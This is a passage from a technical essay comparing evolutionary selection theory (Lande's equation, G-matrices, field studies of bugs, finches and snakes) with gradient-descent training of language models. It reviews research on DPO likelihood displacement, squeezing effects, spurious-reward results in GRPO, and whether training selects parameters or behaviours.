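A smaller study found a much clearer conflict between direct selection and the overall outcome. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced the regression method that biologists use to estimate β. One of its examples was a sample of 94 bugs, 39 of them alive, collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. According to Holsinger's account, a larger thorax (the middle part of the body) made a bug more likely to survive if its other measurements were equal, with a direct effect of +0.58. Yet the survivors'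 thoraxes were on average 0.06 standard deviations smaller than those of the whole sample.

Strong selection for smaller wings explains most of this. Its direct effect on wing size was −0.74, and wing size had a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size, so it contributed −0.53 to the change in the thorax. Two other body parts contributed −0.10 and −0.02. Adding these three contributions to the direct effect on the thorax gives −0.07, which matches the measured shift of −0.06 apart from rounding. That shift is too small to distinguish reliably from zero, but the three contributions cancelled nearly all of a strong direct effect.

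The bug figures describe survivors, not their offspring, so they measure selection within a generation. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) distinguishes this from the evolutionary response to selection. The finch averages for 1978 are more informative about evolution, but they are weaker evidence of a penalty.

### Working backwards from the change

If someone knows *G* or *K*, they can solve the equation for how much the objective favours each behaviour. In the warmth and praise example, multiplying the changes (0.76, 0.5) by the inverse of *K* recovers the true values, 1 for warmth and −0.3 for praise. The objective therefore penalises praise, even though the rise in both behaviours could suggest that it favours both.

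Stevan Arnold applied this method to garter snakes in California. Holsinger reports that inland snakes had about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. When the G-matrix is taken into account, Arnold's figures imply that selection on body vertebrae produced 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae. This estimate depends on the assumptions that *G* stayed constant and that selection, not chance, separated the populations.

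The reverse calculation fails when two traits always change together. If every entry of *K* is 1, then β = (1, −0.3) and β = (0.35, 0.35) both change each behaviour by 0.7, so we cannot tell from the two changes whether the objective penalises praise or favours it. The depth and width of finches' beaks present a similar but less extreme problem.

### When the benefit runs out

A single step shows only how praise starts to change. Over many steps, the benefit of extra warmth may shrink, because replies that are already warm gain little from becoming warmer. A simple way to model this is to let direct selection on warmth fall as warmth rises:

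β = (1 − *b*₁, −0.3)

Both behaviours are measured relative to their initial levels, so they start at zero, and *K* is the same as before. At each step, praise changes by 0.8(1 − *b*₁) − 0.3, multiplied by the step size. This change is positive until *b*₁ reaches 0.625 and negative afterwards. The table shows this process with a step size of 0.01, alongside the results for a network in which every entry of *K* is 1.

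| Steps | Warmth, coupling 0.8 | Praise, coupling 0.8 | Warmth and praise, coupling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 172 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 561 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | −0.47 | 0.70 |

With a coupling of 0.8, praise rises temporarily as a side effect. It peaks after about 172 steps, returns to its starting level after about 561, and then keeps falling. (In a real model, it would stop falling once replies contained no praise.) The objective improves throughout, even while praise is rising.

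With a coupling of 1, praise rises to 0.7 and stays there. Lowering praise without changing warmth would still improve the objective, but no change to the parameters can do that, because the two behaviours have identical gradients and any small step moves them equally. Training stops because the benefit of more warmth is 0.3 at this point, which exactly offsets the penalty on more praise.

A side effect can go away only if some change to the parameters reduces it without reducing the useful behaviour equally. Such a change can exist even when the two are strongly coupled. In wild radish flowers, for example, the lengths of the filament and the corolla tube have a genetic correlation of about 0.85, but artificial selection still moved them rapidly in opposite directions.

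The correction can be very slow, though. If the coupling in the example is 0.99, praise takes about 11,700 steps to return to its starting level, compared with 561 for a coupling of 0.8. Engineers who stopped training after a thousand steps would find it hard to tell this temporary increase from a permanent one.

Svensson describes a similar delay in evolution. When correlations among traits do not line up with the direction of selection, a population takes a curved path towards the best combination of traits and arrives later. It may not arrive at all if there are several good combinations. LibreTexts presents simulations in which populations that start from the same place can climb to different fitness peaks depending on how their traits are correlated.

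### When the benefit keeps coming

A side effect can also last when the traits are separable, if the pressure on the useful trait never stops. Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2004), in *Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix*, showed this in simulated populations, typically of 256 adults, with two traits. Each of 50 genes affected both traits. In one set of simulations, the best value of the first trait rose by a small fixed amount every generation, while the best value of the second stayed the same.

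The second trait stayed close to its best value when mutations affected the traits independently. But when mutations tended to raise or lower both traits together, selection on the first trait pulled the second well above its best value and held it there. Jones and colleagues called this the "flying-kite effect" because the second trait rose higher, like a kite, as the link between the traits got stronger. When the link was strong, the loss of fitness was large enough to drive populations with low reproductive potential extinct.

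In Lande's equation, direct selection pushes the second trait back more strongly the further it moves from its best value, so the trait settles where this push cancels the indirect push from the first trait. When the effects of mutations on the two traits have a correlation of 0.5, the formula and average G-matrix that Jones and colleagues give put the second trait about 0.57 units above its best value, where a unit is one standard deviation of the variation caused by the environment. Without the correlation, the gap in their simulations was only 0.03 units.

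The same thing happens in the chatbot example if the benefit of warmth stays at 1 and the penalty on praise grows with the amount of praise, so that β = (1, −*b*₂). Praise then rises to 0.8, where 0.8 − *b*₂ is zero, and stays there while warmth keeps growing. This could happen in training if developers kept collecting comparisons between fresh replies and users always preferred the warmer one.

### Limits of the equation

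The kernel equation assumes that the list of behaviours includes everything through which the parameters affect the objective. If users also reward humour, and humour shares parameters with praise, a list containing only warmth and praise will give the wrong prediction. Field biologists have the same problem. CSHL Press notes that unmeasured traits could have caused the differences in survival among the finches, although separate evidence that deeper beaks crack larger seeds makes the usual explanation, beak depth, more convincing.

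Like any calculation from gradients, the equation is accurate only for small steps. Training on small batches of examples also adds noise to each step.

The choice of optimiser can also decide whether a penalised behaviour grows. *K* as defined above applies to plain gradient descent. If an optimiser multiplies each parameter's step by a separate factor, that parameter's products in *K* must be multiplied by the same factor. In the two-parameter version of the example, suppose the optimiser makes the second parameter's steps ten times larger. The coupling stays at 0.8, but the diagonal entry for praise rises from 1 to 4.24. Praise now changes by 0.8 − 0.3 × 4.24 = −0.47, so it falls from the first step. Adam rescales steps in roughly this way, but it also averages recent gradients, so each step partly reflects earlier batches.

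The largest complication over a long run is that *K* changes. Theorists distinguish *fixed-kernel* or "lazy" training from *feature learning*. In lazy training, the gradients of the behaviours hardly change, so the network acts much like a linear regression on a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much each feature contributes. In feature learning, training changes the features themselves, which changes the gradients and therefore *K*.

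For example, in a network with three parameters, *w* sets the strength of a shared feature, and *u* and *v* set how strongly that feature affects warmth and praise, so warmth is *uw* and praise is *vw*. The coupling between them is *uv*, and the diagonal entries of *K* are *w*² + *u*² and *w*² + *v*². If *u* and *v* start at 1 and *w* starts at 0.5, *K* is 1.25 times the table used above. The relative coupling, which is the coupling divided by the square root of the product of the diagonal entries, is then 0.8.

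With β = (1, −0.3) and a step size of 0.1, the first step raises *u* to 1.05 and *w* to 0.57, and lowers *v* to 0.985. Warmth rises from 0.5 to 0.599 and praise from 0.5 to 0.561, close to the 0.595 and 0.563 that the equation predicts. But the relative coupling falls to 0.76 after this step and to 0.58 after five, so training is separating the two behaviours while it increases both. Training can also tie them more closely together. If the objective instead penalised both behaviours equally, with β = (−1, −1), the first step would weaken the shared feature and raise the relative coupling to 0.91.

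The G-matrix changes too, and biologists have long argued about how stable it is. Lande's equation does not require a constant *G*, as Jones and colleagues point out, but forecasting over many generations requires knowing how *G* will change. In their simulations, the G-matrix kept its orientation better when selection pushed the population in a direction in which it had plenty of genetic variation than when selection pushed across that direction.

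The evolution of real populations has been hard to predict. *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies* notes that in most studies the observed response differed from the prediction of the breeder's equation, which Lande's equation extends to several traits. Neural network researchers have an advantage because they can compute the gradients directly and update *K* as training proceeds. But a table measured only at the start may still be a poor guide to where training ends.

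## Has a penalised behaviour been seen to grow in language models?

Language models sometimes change in the opposite direction to what their training rewards. In most documented cases, a rewarded reply becomes less likely, but the evidence of a penalised behaviour growing is weaker. The two main candidates are models that complied with more unsafe requests after training that favoured refusals, and a model that got better at mathematics after training that rewarded wrong answers.

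A reply's probability can change because replies share parameters, as in the kernel equation, because the probabilities of all replies must sum to one, or because the optimiser adds a push that is not part of the objective.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, after a person or another model has marked one of them as better. It needs no separate reward model. If y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

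−ln σ(c × [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began, c is a positive constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The loss falls whenever the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If their probabilities fall from 10% and 5% to 4% and 0.5%, the preferred reply goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to eight times as likely, and with c = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The 10.5 percentage points they lost go to other replies, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

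The kernel equation shows when this will happen. DPO rewards the log-probability of y⁺ and penalises that of y⁻ equally, so the log-probability of y⁺ changes in proportion to its own diagonal entry minus the coupling, and that of y⁻ in proportion to the coupling minus its own diagonal entry. With diagonal entries of 1 for y⁺ and 4 for y⁻ and a coupling of 1.5, the changes are −0.5 and −2.5. If the diagonal entries were swapped, the changes would be +2.5 and +0.5, and the rejected reply would become more likely despite the penalty. In experiments, both replies usually become less likely.

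### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred replies while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed the effect on complications such as long replies, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these by training on a single prompt with one-token replies. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Some of the lost probability went to "No" with a leading space, which is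 harmless, but "Yes" was also among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained.

A language model gives each token a raw score by multiplying the token's unembedding (a list of numbers) by the network's final activations, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get probabilities. "No" and "Never" have similar unembeddings, so a change in the activations that lowers the score of "Never" tends to lower the score of "No" too. The direction that separates the two tokens may have little to do with "No" and happen to favour "Yes".

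A made-up example with one activation, *h*, shows the effect. The unembeddings are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Raising *h* by 1 increases the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1, as DPO requires, but it also lowers the score of "No" by 1 and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. Starting probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never" become 53%, 46% and 1%.

For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived the *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES. They sum the final activations across the tokens of each reply, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. This has the same form as the coupling minus the preferred reply's diagonal entry, with activations in place of full gradients. The derivation assumes that training can change each activation freely, so the measure needed testing on real networks.

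They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES, and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The likelihood of the preferred replies fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the effect. This is good evidence for shared gradients, and it comes close to measuring the coupling directly.

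Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined individual training steps in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. After one step on a single pair, the preferred reply became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other replies hardly changed. A reply similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. After one step on a batch of pairs, many of the preferred replies became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop partly to correlations in meaning between replies, which cause the update for one pair to affect the others.

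However, training on one pair at a time would not always prevent the problem, since "No" lost probability when it and "Never" were the only pair. Kim and colleagues predict each reply's change with a theorem in which the change depends on the reply's own gradient and not on its overlap with others. The theorem describes the case without spillover, and whether a pair fits that case depends on how much its two replies share.

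### Training for refusal that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues also took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant reply, and a reward model chose between replies of the same type.

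DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, similar to the "No" and "Never" experiment. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of others, and compliant replies became more likely.

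Compliance therefore grew although no pair preferred it to refusal and some pairs penalised it. But most pairs did not compare the two, and a few contained two compliant replies, so one compliant reply had to be preferred. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant replies, refusals fell as they had with the full dataset. So the growth seems to come mainly from pairs that did not compare compliance with refusal, and it outweighed the penalty from the pairs that did.

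Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the effect. Refusals rose, and by more than when training used all the pairs and added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred replies. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

This repair supports their account, but the filter both reduces the overlap between the replies in each pair and increases the share of pairs that penalise compliance. The share rises because pairs with one refusal and one compliant reply tend to have lower CHES scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant replies. CHES does not measure the coupling between refusing and complying, so we can't tell from this result how much each change contributed.

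### The squeezing effect

A reply can also lose probability without sharing any parameters with the penalised one. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) identified a *squeezing effect* caused by how models turn raw scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses among four replies, each with its own adjustable raw score. One gradient step that penalises reply D lowers D's score and raises every other score in proportion to that reply's current probability, so the most likely reply gets by far the largest increase. The table shows the effect of penalising D, and of penalising A instead, with a step size of 1.

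| Reply | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalising D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but B and C lose more than half of their probability and A gains almost six points. Penalising A, which was already likely, makes all the others more likely. Ren and Sutherland prove for simple models that the penalised output becomes less likely and the most likely of the others becomes more likely. The remaining outputs tend to lose probability, and this tendency is strongest when the model is already confident and the penalised output is already unlikely.

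This matters for DPO because developers often use it with replies written by people or by other models, which the model in training would rarely produce. In experiments with small Pythia and Qwen models, Ren and Sutherland tracked several kinds of reply, including the preferred one and rephrasings of it, and all of them became less likely during DPO. The probability moved to the outputs that were already most likely under the model. The log-probability of the sequence formed by taking the top token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

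Normalisation alone doesn't explain why the *preferred* reply falls. In the four-reply example, a reward for B as strong as the penalty on D would cancel the boost to A, and B would rise to about 15%. Real replies contain many tokens, and once two replies diverge, the model predicts their later tokens from different contexts, so the effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single step has separate factors for the loss, the tangent kernel of the raw scores and the normalisation, and they note that differences in the kernel can change the result. The growth of the top reply is good evidence for squeezing, but the preferred reply probably falls partly because of shared gradients.

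Their experiments with supervised fine-tuning separate the effects of shared gradients and normalisation more clearly. Fine-tuning on preferred replies at first made the rejected replies slightly more likely, although the model never trained on them, and later made them less likely. Random strings of words, whose gradients should overlap little with those of ordinary English, became less likely from the start. Shared gradients raised the probability of text similar to the preferred replies while the updates were large, and normalisation lowered it once the updates shrank.

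As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected replies before DPO, to make the rejected ones less unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the model's replies above those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process images as well as text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected replies on which the loss is already small but the gradient is still large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same approach to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and proposes a score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

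### Rewards for wrong and random answers

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several replies to each problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so replies scoring above the mean become more likely and those below it less likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

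Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this reward with much worse ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
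| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded replies that gave that answer. Correct replies earned nothing, yet the model became much more accurate on the test.

The reward penalised correct answers to the training problems, but the 24.1-point gain in correct answers was measured on different problems, so it may not show a penalised behaviour growing. The model could have learned to give particular wrong answers to the training problems and improved on other problems through habits that right and wrong answers share.

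Shao and colleagues suggested two such habits. The first is mostly sound reasoning, which the reward could have reinforced because many of the wrong answers were close to the truth. The second is giving a readable final answer, which a reply needed to get any reward. They also noticed that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its replies did this, and they were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of replies with code to 90% or more under all the weak and faulty rewards.

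To test whether code was responsible for the gains, the researchers told the model to start with "Let's solve this using Python", which alone raised its accuracy to 64.4%. They then rewarded wrong answers only in replies without Python. The gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, though gains on harder tests shrank, so code cannot fully explain why rewarding wrong answers improved accuracy. Rewarding boxed answers, by contrast, stopped helping once replies with Python earned no reward.

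The coin-toss reward is a different case, because it neither rewards nor penalises accuracy. Its effect doesn't come from rewarding mostly correct replies either. If most of the rewarded replies are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and their effects on training cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues traced the gain to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 can't reach its limit of 1.02 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases in less likely tokens more than in very likely ones, which favours what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and the results varied widely from run to run. Shao and colleagues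 revised the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* in February 2026 to give clipping as the explanation, and the conference version presents the gains as amplified habits that need not reflect new ability.

### Had the model already seen the test?

The same rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that Qwen improved because test problems had leaked into its pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test released later, both rates were 0%.

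They also found that the starting score was too low. Qwen's base model did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, and much of the improvement only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly objected that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat what the original model achieves with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

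Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, and random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. Inverting the reward, so that better answers scored lower, made performance collapse. In this experiment the reward and the test measured the same ability, and the penalised behaviour shrank.

Leakage explains much of the original result, but later experiments suggest it isn't the only cause of gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another model from Qwen's developers. They also calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. Random rewards do less damage to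 stronger models, because stronger models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the replies was enough to explain the difference between models. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when developers had begun training it on more selective data. They then trained both versions on the same stored replies with the same random rewards. On one set of replies, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. On the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The difference between the versions must therefore come from their parameters.

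The task used synthetic problems, so leaked test answers are unlikely to explain the results. But the most striking results are the best of many runs. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain on that set of replies was 4.5 points. Random rewards push each run in an arbitrary direction, so picking the best run makes the effect look more dependable than it is.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, presents clipping, leakage and model strength as competing explanations. It leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

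### Sorting the cases by score and direction

| Behaviour | Direct score | Change | Mechanism best supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply in DPO | Rewarded | Often shrinks | Shared gradients, with normalisation adding to the effect |
| Model's most likely reply in DPO | Usually none | Grows | Probabilities summing to one |
| Compliance with unsafe requests | Penalised in some pairs, not scored against refusal in the rest | Grew | Probably shared gradients |
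| Accuracy on MATH-500 after rewards for wrong answers | Penalised, but on other problems | Grew in Qwen | Unsettled: shared habits, recalled answers or both |
| Accuracy after random rewards | None | Grew in some models and runs | Disputed: clipping, leakage or properties of the starting model |
| Accuracy on new arithmetic with an inverted reward | Penalised | Shrank | Direct selection |

None of these studies both shows a penalised behaviour growing and measures the coupling that would make it grow. The refusal experiment comes closest, and an extension of it could test the kernel equation directly. Experimenters would keep only the mixed pairs and add a separate objective whose gradient overlaps with that of compliance. Before each step, they would calculate the overlap and predict whether compliance will rise despite the penalty. They could then remove the overlapping part of the gradient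 and check that compliance falls.

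## Are the parameters selected, or the behaviours?

In the refusal experiment, the training data consisted of comparisons between replies, but the updates changed only parameters, so we could say that training selected either the replies or the parameters. It is also debatable whether gradient descent selects anything at all, because it lacks several things that biologists usually require for selection.

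### Does gradient descent select at all?

Lewontin's conditions apply to a population that varies and reproduces, whereas ordinary training keeps modifying a single network. Gradient steps are also computed to reduce the loss, while mutations arise whether or not they help.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need a population. Arthur gives three conditions for *cumulative selection*:

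- The features of a system vary randomly over time.
- Some states of the system last longer than others.
- The current state lasts about as long as recent states did, so changes can build on one another.

Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions also meet these, but so can a single object. Arthur's example, which comes from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander, is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins every wheel once a second until they all spell a particular phrase can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected wait is about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order.

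Arthur applies the conditions to gradient descent on random batches of data, which make the parameters vary. Parameters far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while those near it have small gradients and last longer. Small steps keep each state close to the one before. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation, compares this to selective breeding, and says the example is meant "mostly to stimulate ideas".

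One weakness is that parameters also last wherever the gradient is small, even if the loss is high. For example, if a model's output is the product of two parameters, *u* and *v*, the gradient is zero at *u* = *v* = 0 whatever the target, so gradient descent would stay there indefinitely.

A result from physics addresses the complaint about aimed variation more directly. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a method that never computes a gradient. It adds a small random number to each parameter of one network and checks the loss. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ*L*), where β is a positive constant, and otherwise restores the old parameters.

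A case with one parameter shows why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the loss has a positive slope *g*, and mutations of +δ and −δ are equally likely. The method always accepts −δ, which lowers the loss. It accepts +δ with a probability of about 1 − β*g*δ. The average movement per trial is therefore

½ × (−δ) + ½ × δ(1 − β*g*δ) = −½βδ²*g*

which is a gradient step with a step size of ½βδ². Whitelam and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters when the mutations are small. Any single trial is nearly all noise: with a slope of 2, β = 1 and mutations of 0.01, the average movement is only a hundredth of the size of a mutation. But the average over many runs follows gradient descent. If the method accepts only changes that don't raise the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the steepness.

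Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this result "scientifically inert" for biologists because the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics rather than population genetics. Grimmer starts from an asexual population with blind mutation. In this account, gradient descent on random batches becomes a faithful simulation of evolution once the programmer adds the right amount of random noise to stand for genetic drift. Adam needs this noise too, along with a change to how it averages past gradients. Engineers don't normally add the noise, so by Grimmer's standard ordinary training resembles evolution without simulating it.

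Whether gradient descent "selects" therefore depends partly on the definition. In the broad sense it does, because it makes changes according to their effect on a score and those changes accumulate. Whitelam and colleagues found that a blind process can follow the same path on average, which suggests that aimed variation is not a decisive objection to calling gradient descent selection. The lack of competing variants matters more, because it weakens the usual argument for treating small units as what is selected.

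### The case for parameters

The parameters are the only part of a network that training changes and carries forward. The Adam optimiser also keeps running averages of past gradients, but the finished model doesn't use them. A reply has no lasting effect unless the training program uses it to update the parameters. Copying the parameters into another instance of the program reproduces the same behaviour. This makes parameters look like Hull's replicators.

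But a single weight has no fixed effect. In the model whose output is *uv*, raising *u* raises the output if *v* is positive and lowers it if *v* is negative, much as the sickle allele helps or harms depending on a person's other allele. *Get rich quick* (2024) analyses a model of this kind and notes that multiplying one parameter by any non-zero number and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged. In a larger network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, can change many weights without changing any output.

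Dawkins answered the same objection about genes by comparing them to rowers who are repeatedly shuffled into new crews, as sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations. In gradient descent, each weight works with the same other weights at every step, although their values change. (Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a partial exception.) A weight has an entry in the gradient at each step, but it doesn't build up a record of success across different combinations.

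A better candidate is a direction in parameter space, a pattern of changes to many weights at once. Each gradient step follows one such direction, and the kernel equation depends on the overlap between the directions that increase different behaviours.

### Which direction is steepest?

The steepest direction depends on how the optimiser measures distance. Suppose raising one parameter lowers the loss at a rate of 3, and raising another lowers it at a rate of 1. Among steps with a straight-line length of 1, the best is about (0.95, 0.32), which lowers the loss by 3.16. If each parameter can instead move by at most 1, the best step is (1, 1), which lowers the loss by 4. The straight-line measure gives plain gradient descent, and the limit on each parameter gives sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

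Changing the units of a parameter has a similar effect. If a programmer stores *u*/10 instead of *u*, the network computes the same outputs, but the slope with respect to the stored number is ten times larger, and any change in that number changes *u* by ten times as much. A gradient step therefore moves *u* 100 times as far.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and most training methods in one form:

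Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

Here *f* is the slope of performance, *M* is a matrix that rescales it, *b* covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In a population, *M* contains the variances and covariances of the members' traits. In an optimiser, *M* comes from how distance is measured. Frank shows that the same *M* gives the same average change in either case. Grimmer objects that this form can be used to sort an algorithm into parts, but not to identify which evolutionary process, if any, would carry it out.

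*Fruit of Preterition* connects *M* to the G-matrix. If *J* is the table of the behaviours' gradients, then *G* = *JMJ*ᵀ, where *M* now describes the mutations that tend to arise. The earlier match between *G* and the kernel of plain gradient descent is the special case in which mutations are independent and equally large in every parameter. Biologists can try to measure *M* in a living population, but engineers set it when they choose an optimiser, so the direction that training selects depends on the optimiser as well as the objective.

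*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Alistarh, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimisers differ in the kind of solution they lead to as well as in speed. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compares gradient descent on random batches with a quasi-Newton method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. When the quasi-Newton method fit the training data extensively, it reached lower losses than gradient descent, but its networks did worse on new data.

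### One task, several learning rules

Experiments on arithmetic provide more detailed evidence. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. They held back 40% of the number pairs for testing. They varied the *learning rule*, which combines a method for computing each neuron's training signal with an optimiser.

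Every learning rule fitted the training pairs, but only some produced networks that could add new pairs. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, succeeded with all nine optimisers tested. A rule that kept only the sign of each gradient entry failed, as did feedback alignment, which sends the training signal backwards through fixed random weights. Networks trained with either of these two rules stayed near zero on the test for 15,000 passes through the data.

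The networks that generalised all learned the same algorithm, which represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons. With backpropagation and Adam, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154 neurons out of 256, judging by the sizes of their outgoing weights. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the neurons' gradients to equal size without changing their directions, the effective count rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

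They traced the difference to weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. If a neuron's gradient is small compared with this shrinkage, the neuron ends up almost unused. As a check, they adjusted only the decay for each neuron and left the gradients alone. The algorithm spread out just as widely.

These were tiny networks doing arithmetic, so they don't show how often a change of optimiser would alter a chatbot's behaviour. But the mechanism does extend to language. In a language model with 30 million parameters, balancing the decay cut the share of nearly unused neurons in the examined layers from 24% to 1.3%. In the arithmetic experiments, the task and data alone don't explain which parameters training reached, or even whether the network generalised.

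### The case for behaviours

The biologist Ernst Mayr, like Gould, argued that natural selection acts on organisms and not directly on genes. The philosopher Robert Brandon restated their argument in terms of probability. A *screens off* B from C if, once we know A, B makes no further difference to the probability of C, while knowing B alone is not enough:

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A) ≠ P(C | B)

Brandon claimed that an organism's phenotype, meaning its observable traits, screens off its genes from its reproductive success. In peppered moths, for example, one copy of the dark allele is enough to make a moth dark. If colour is all that matters to birds, they will catch dark moths with one copy as often as those with two. Painting a moth a different colour would change its chances of being caught without changing its genes.

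A training loss computed on outputs depends on the parameters only through those outputs. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same texts have the same pretraining loss, whatever their weights. Reinforcement learning fits Brandon's definition even better, because the model draws its replies at random. The same parameters can produce many replies, so knowing the parameters alone leaves the reward uncertain. Once we know the reply, also knowing the parameters doesn't help us predict its reward.

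The definition doesn't quite work for a supervised loss on fixed examples. The full list of parameters determines every output and therefore the loss, so the inequality fails. Someone who thinks behaviours are selected could appeal to interventions instead. Editing an output before the program scores it changes the score without changing the parameters, whereas changing the parameters without changing the outputs doesn't affect the score.

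Screening off may also show only that outputs come later than parameters in the causal chain. If a reward model scores the replies, its final activations come later still and screen off the reply from the reward, but nobody would conclude that training selected those activations.

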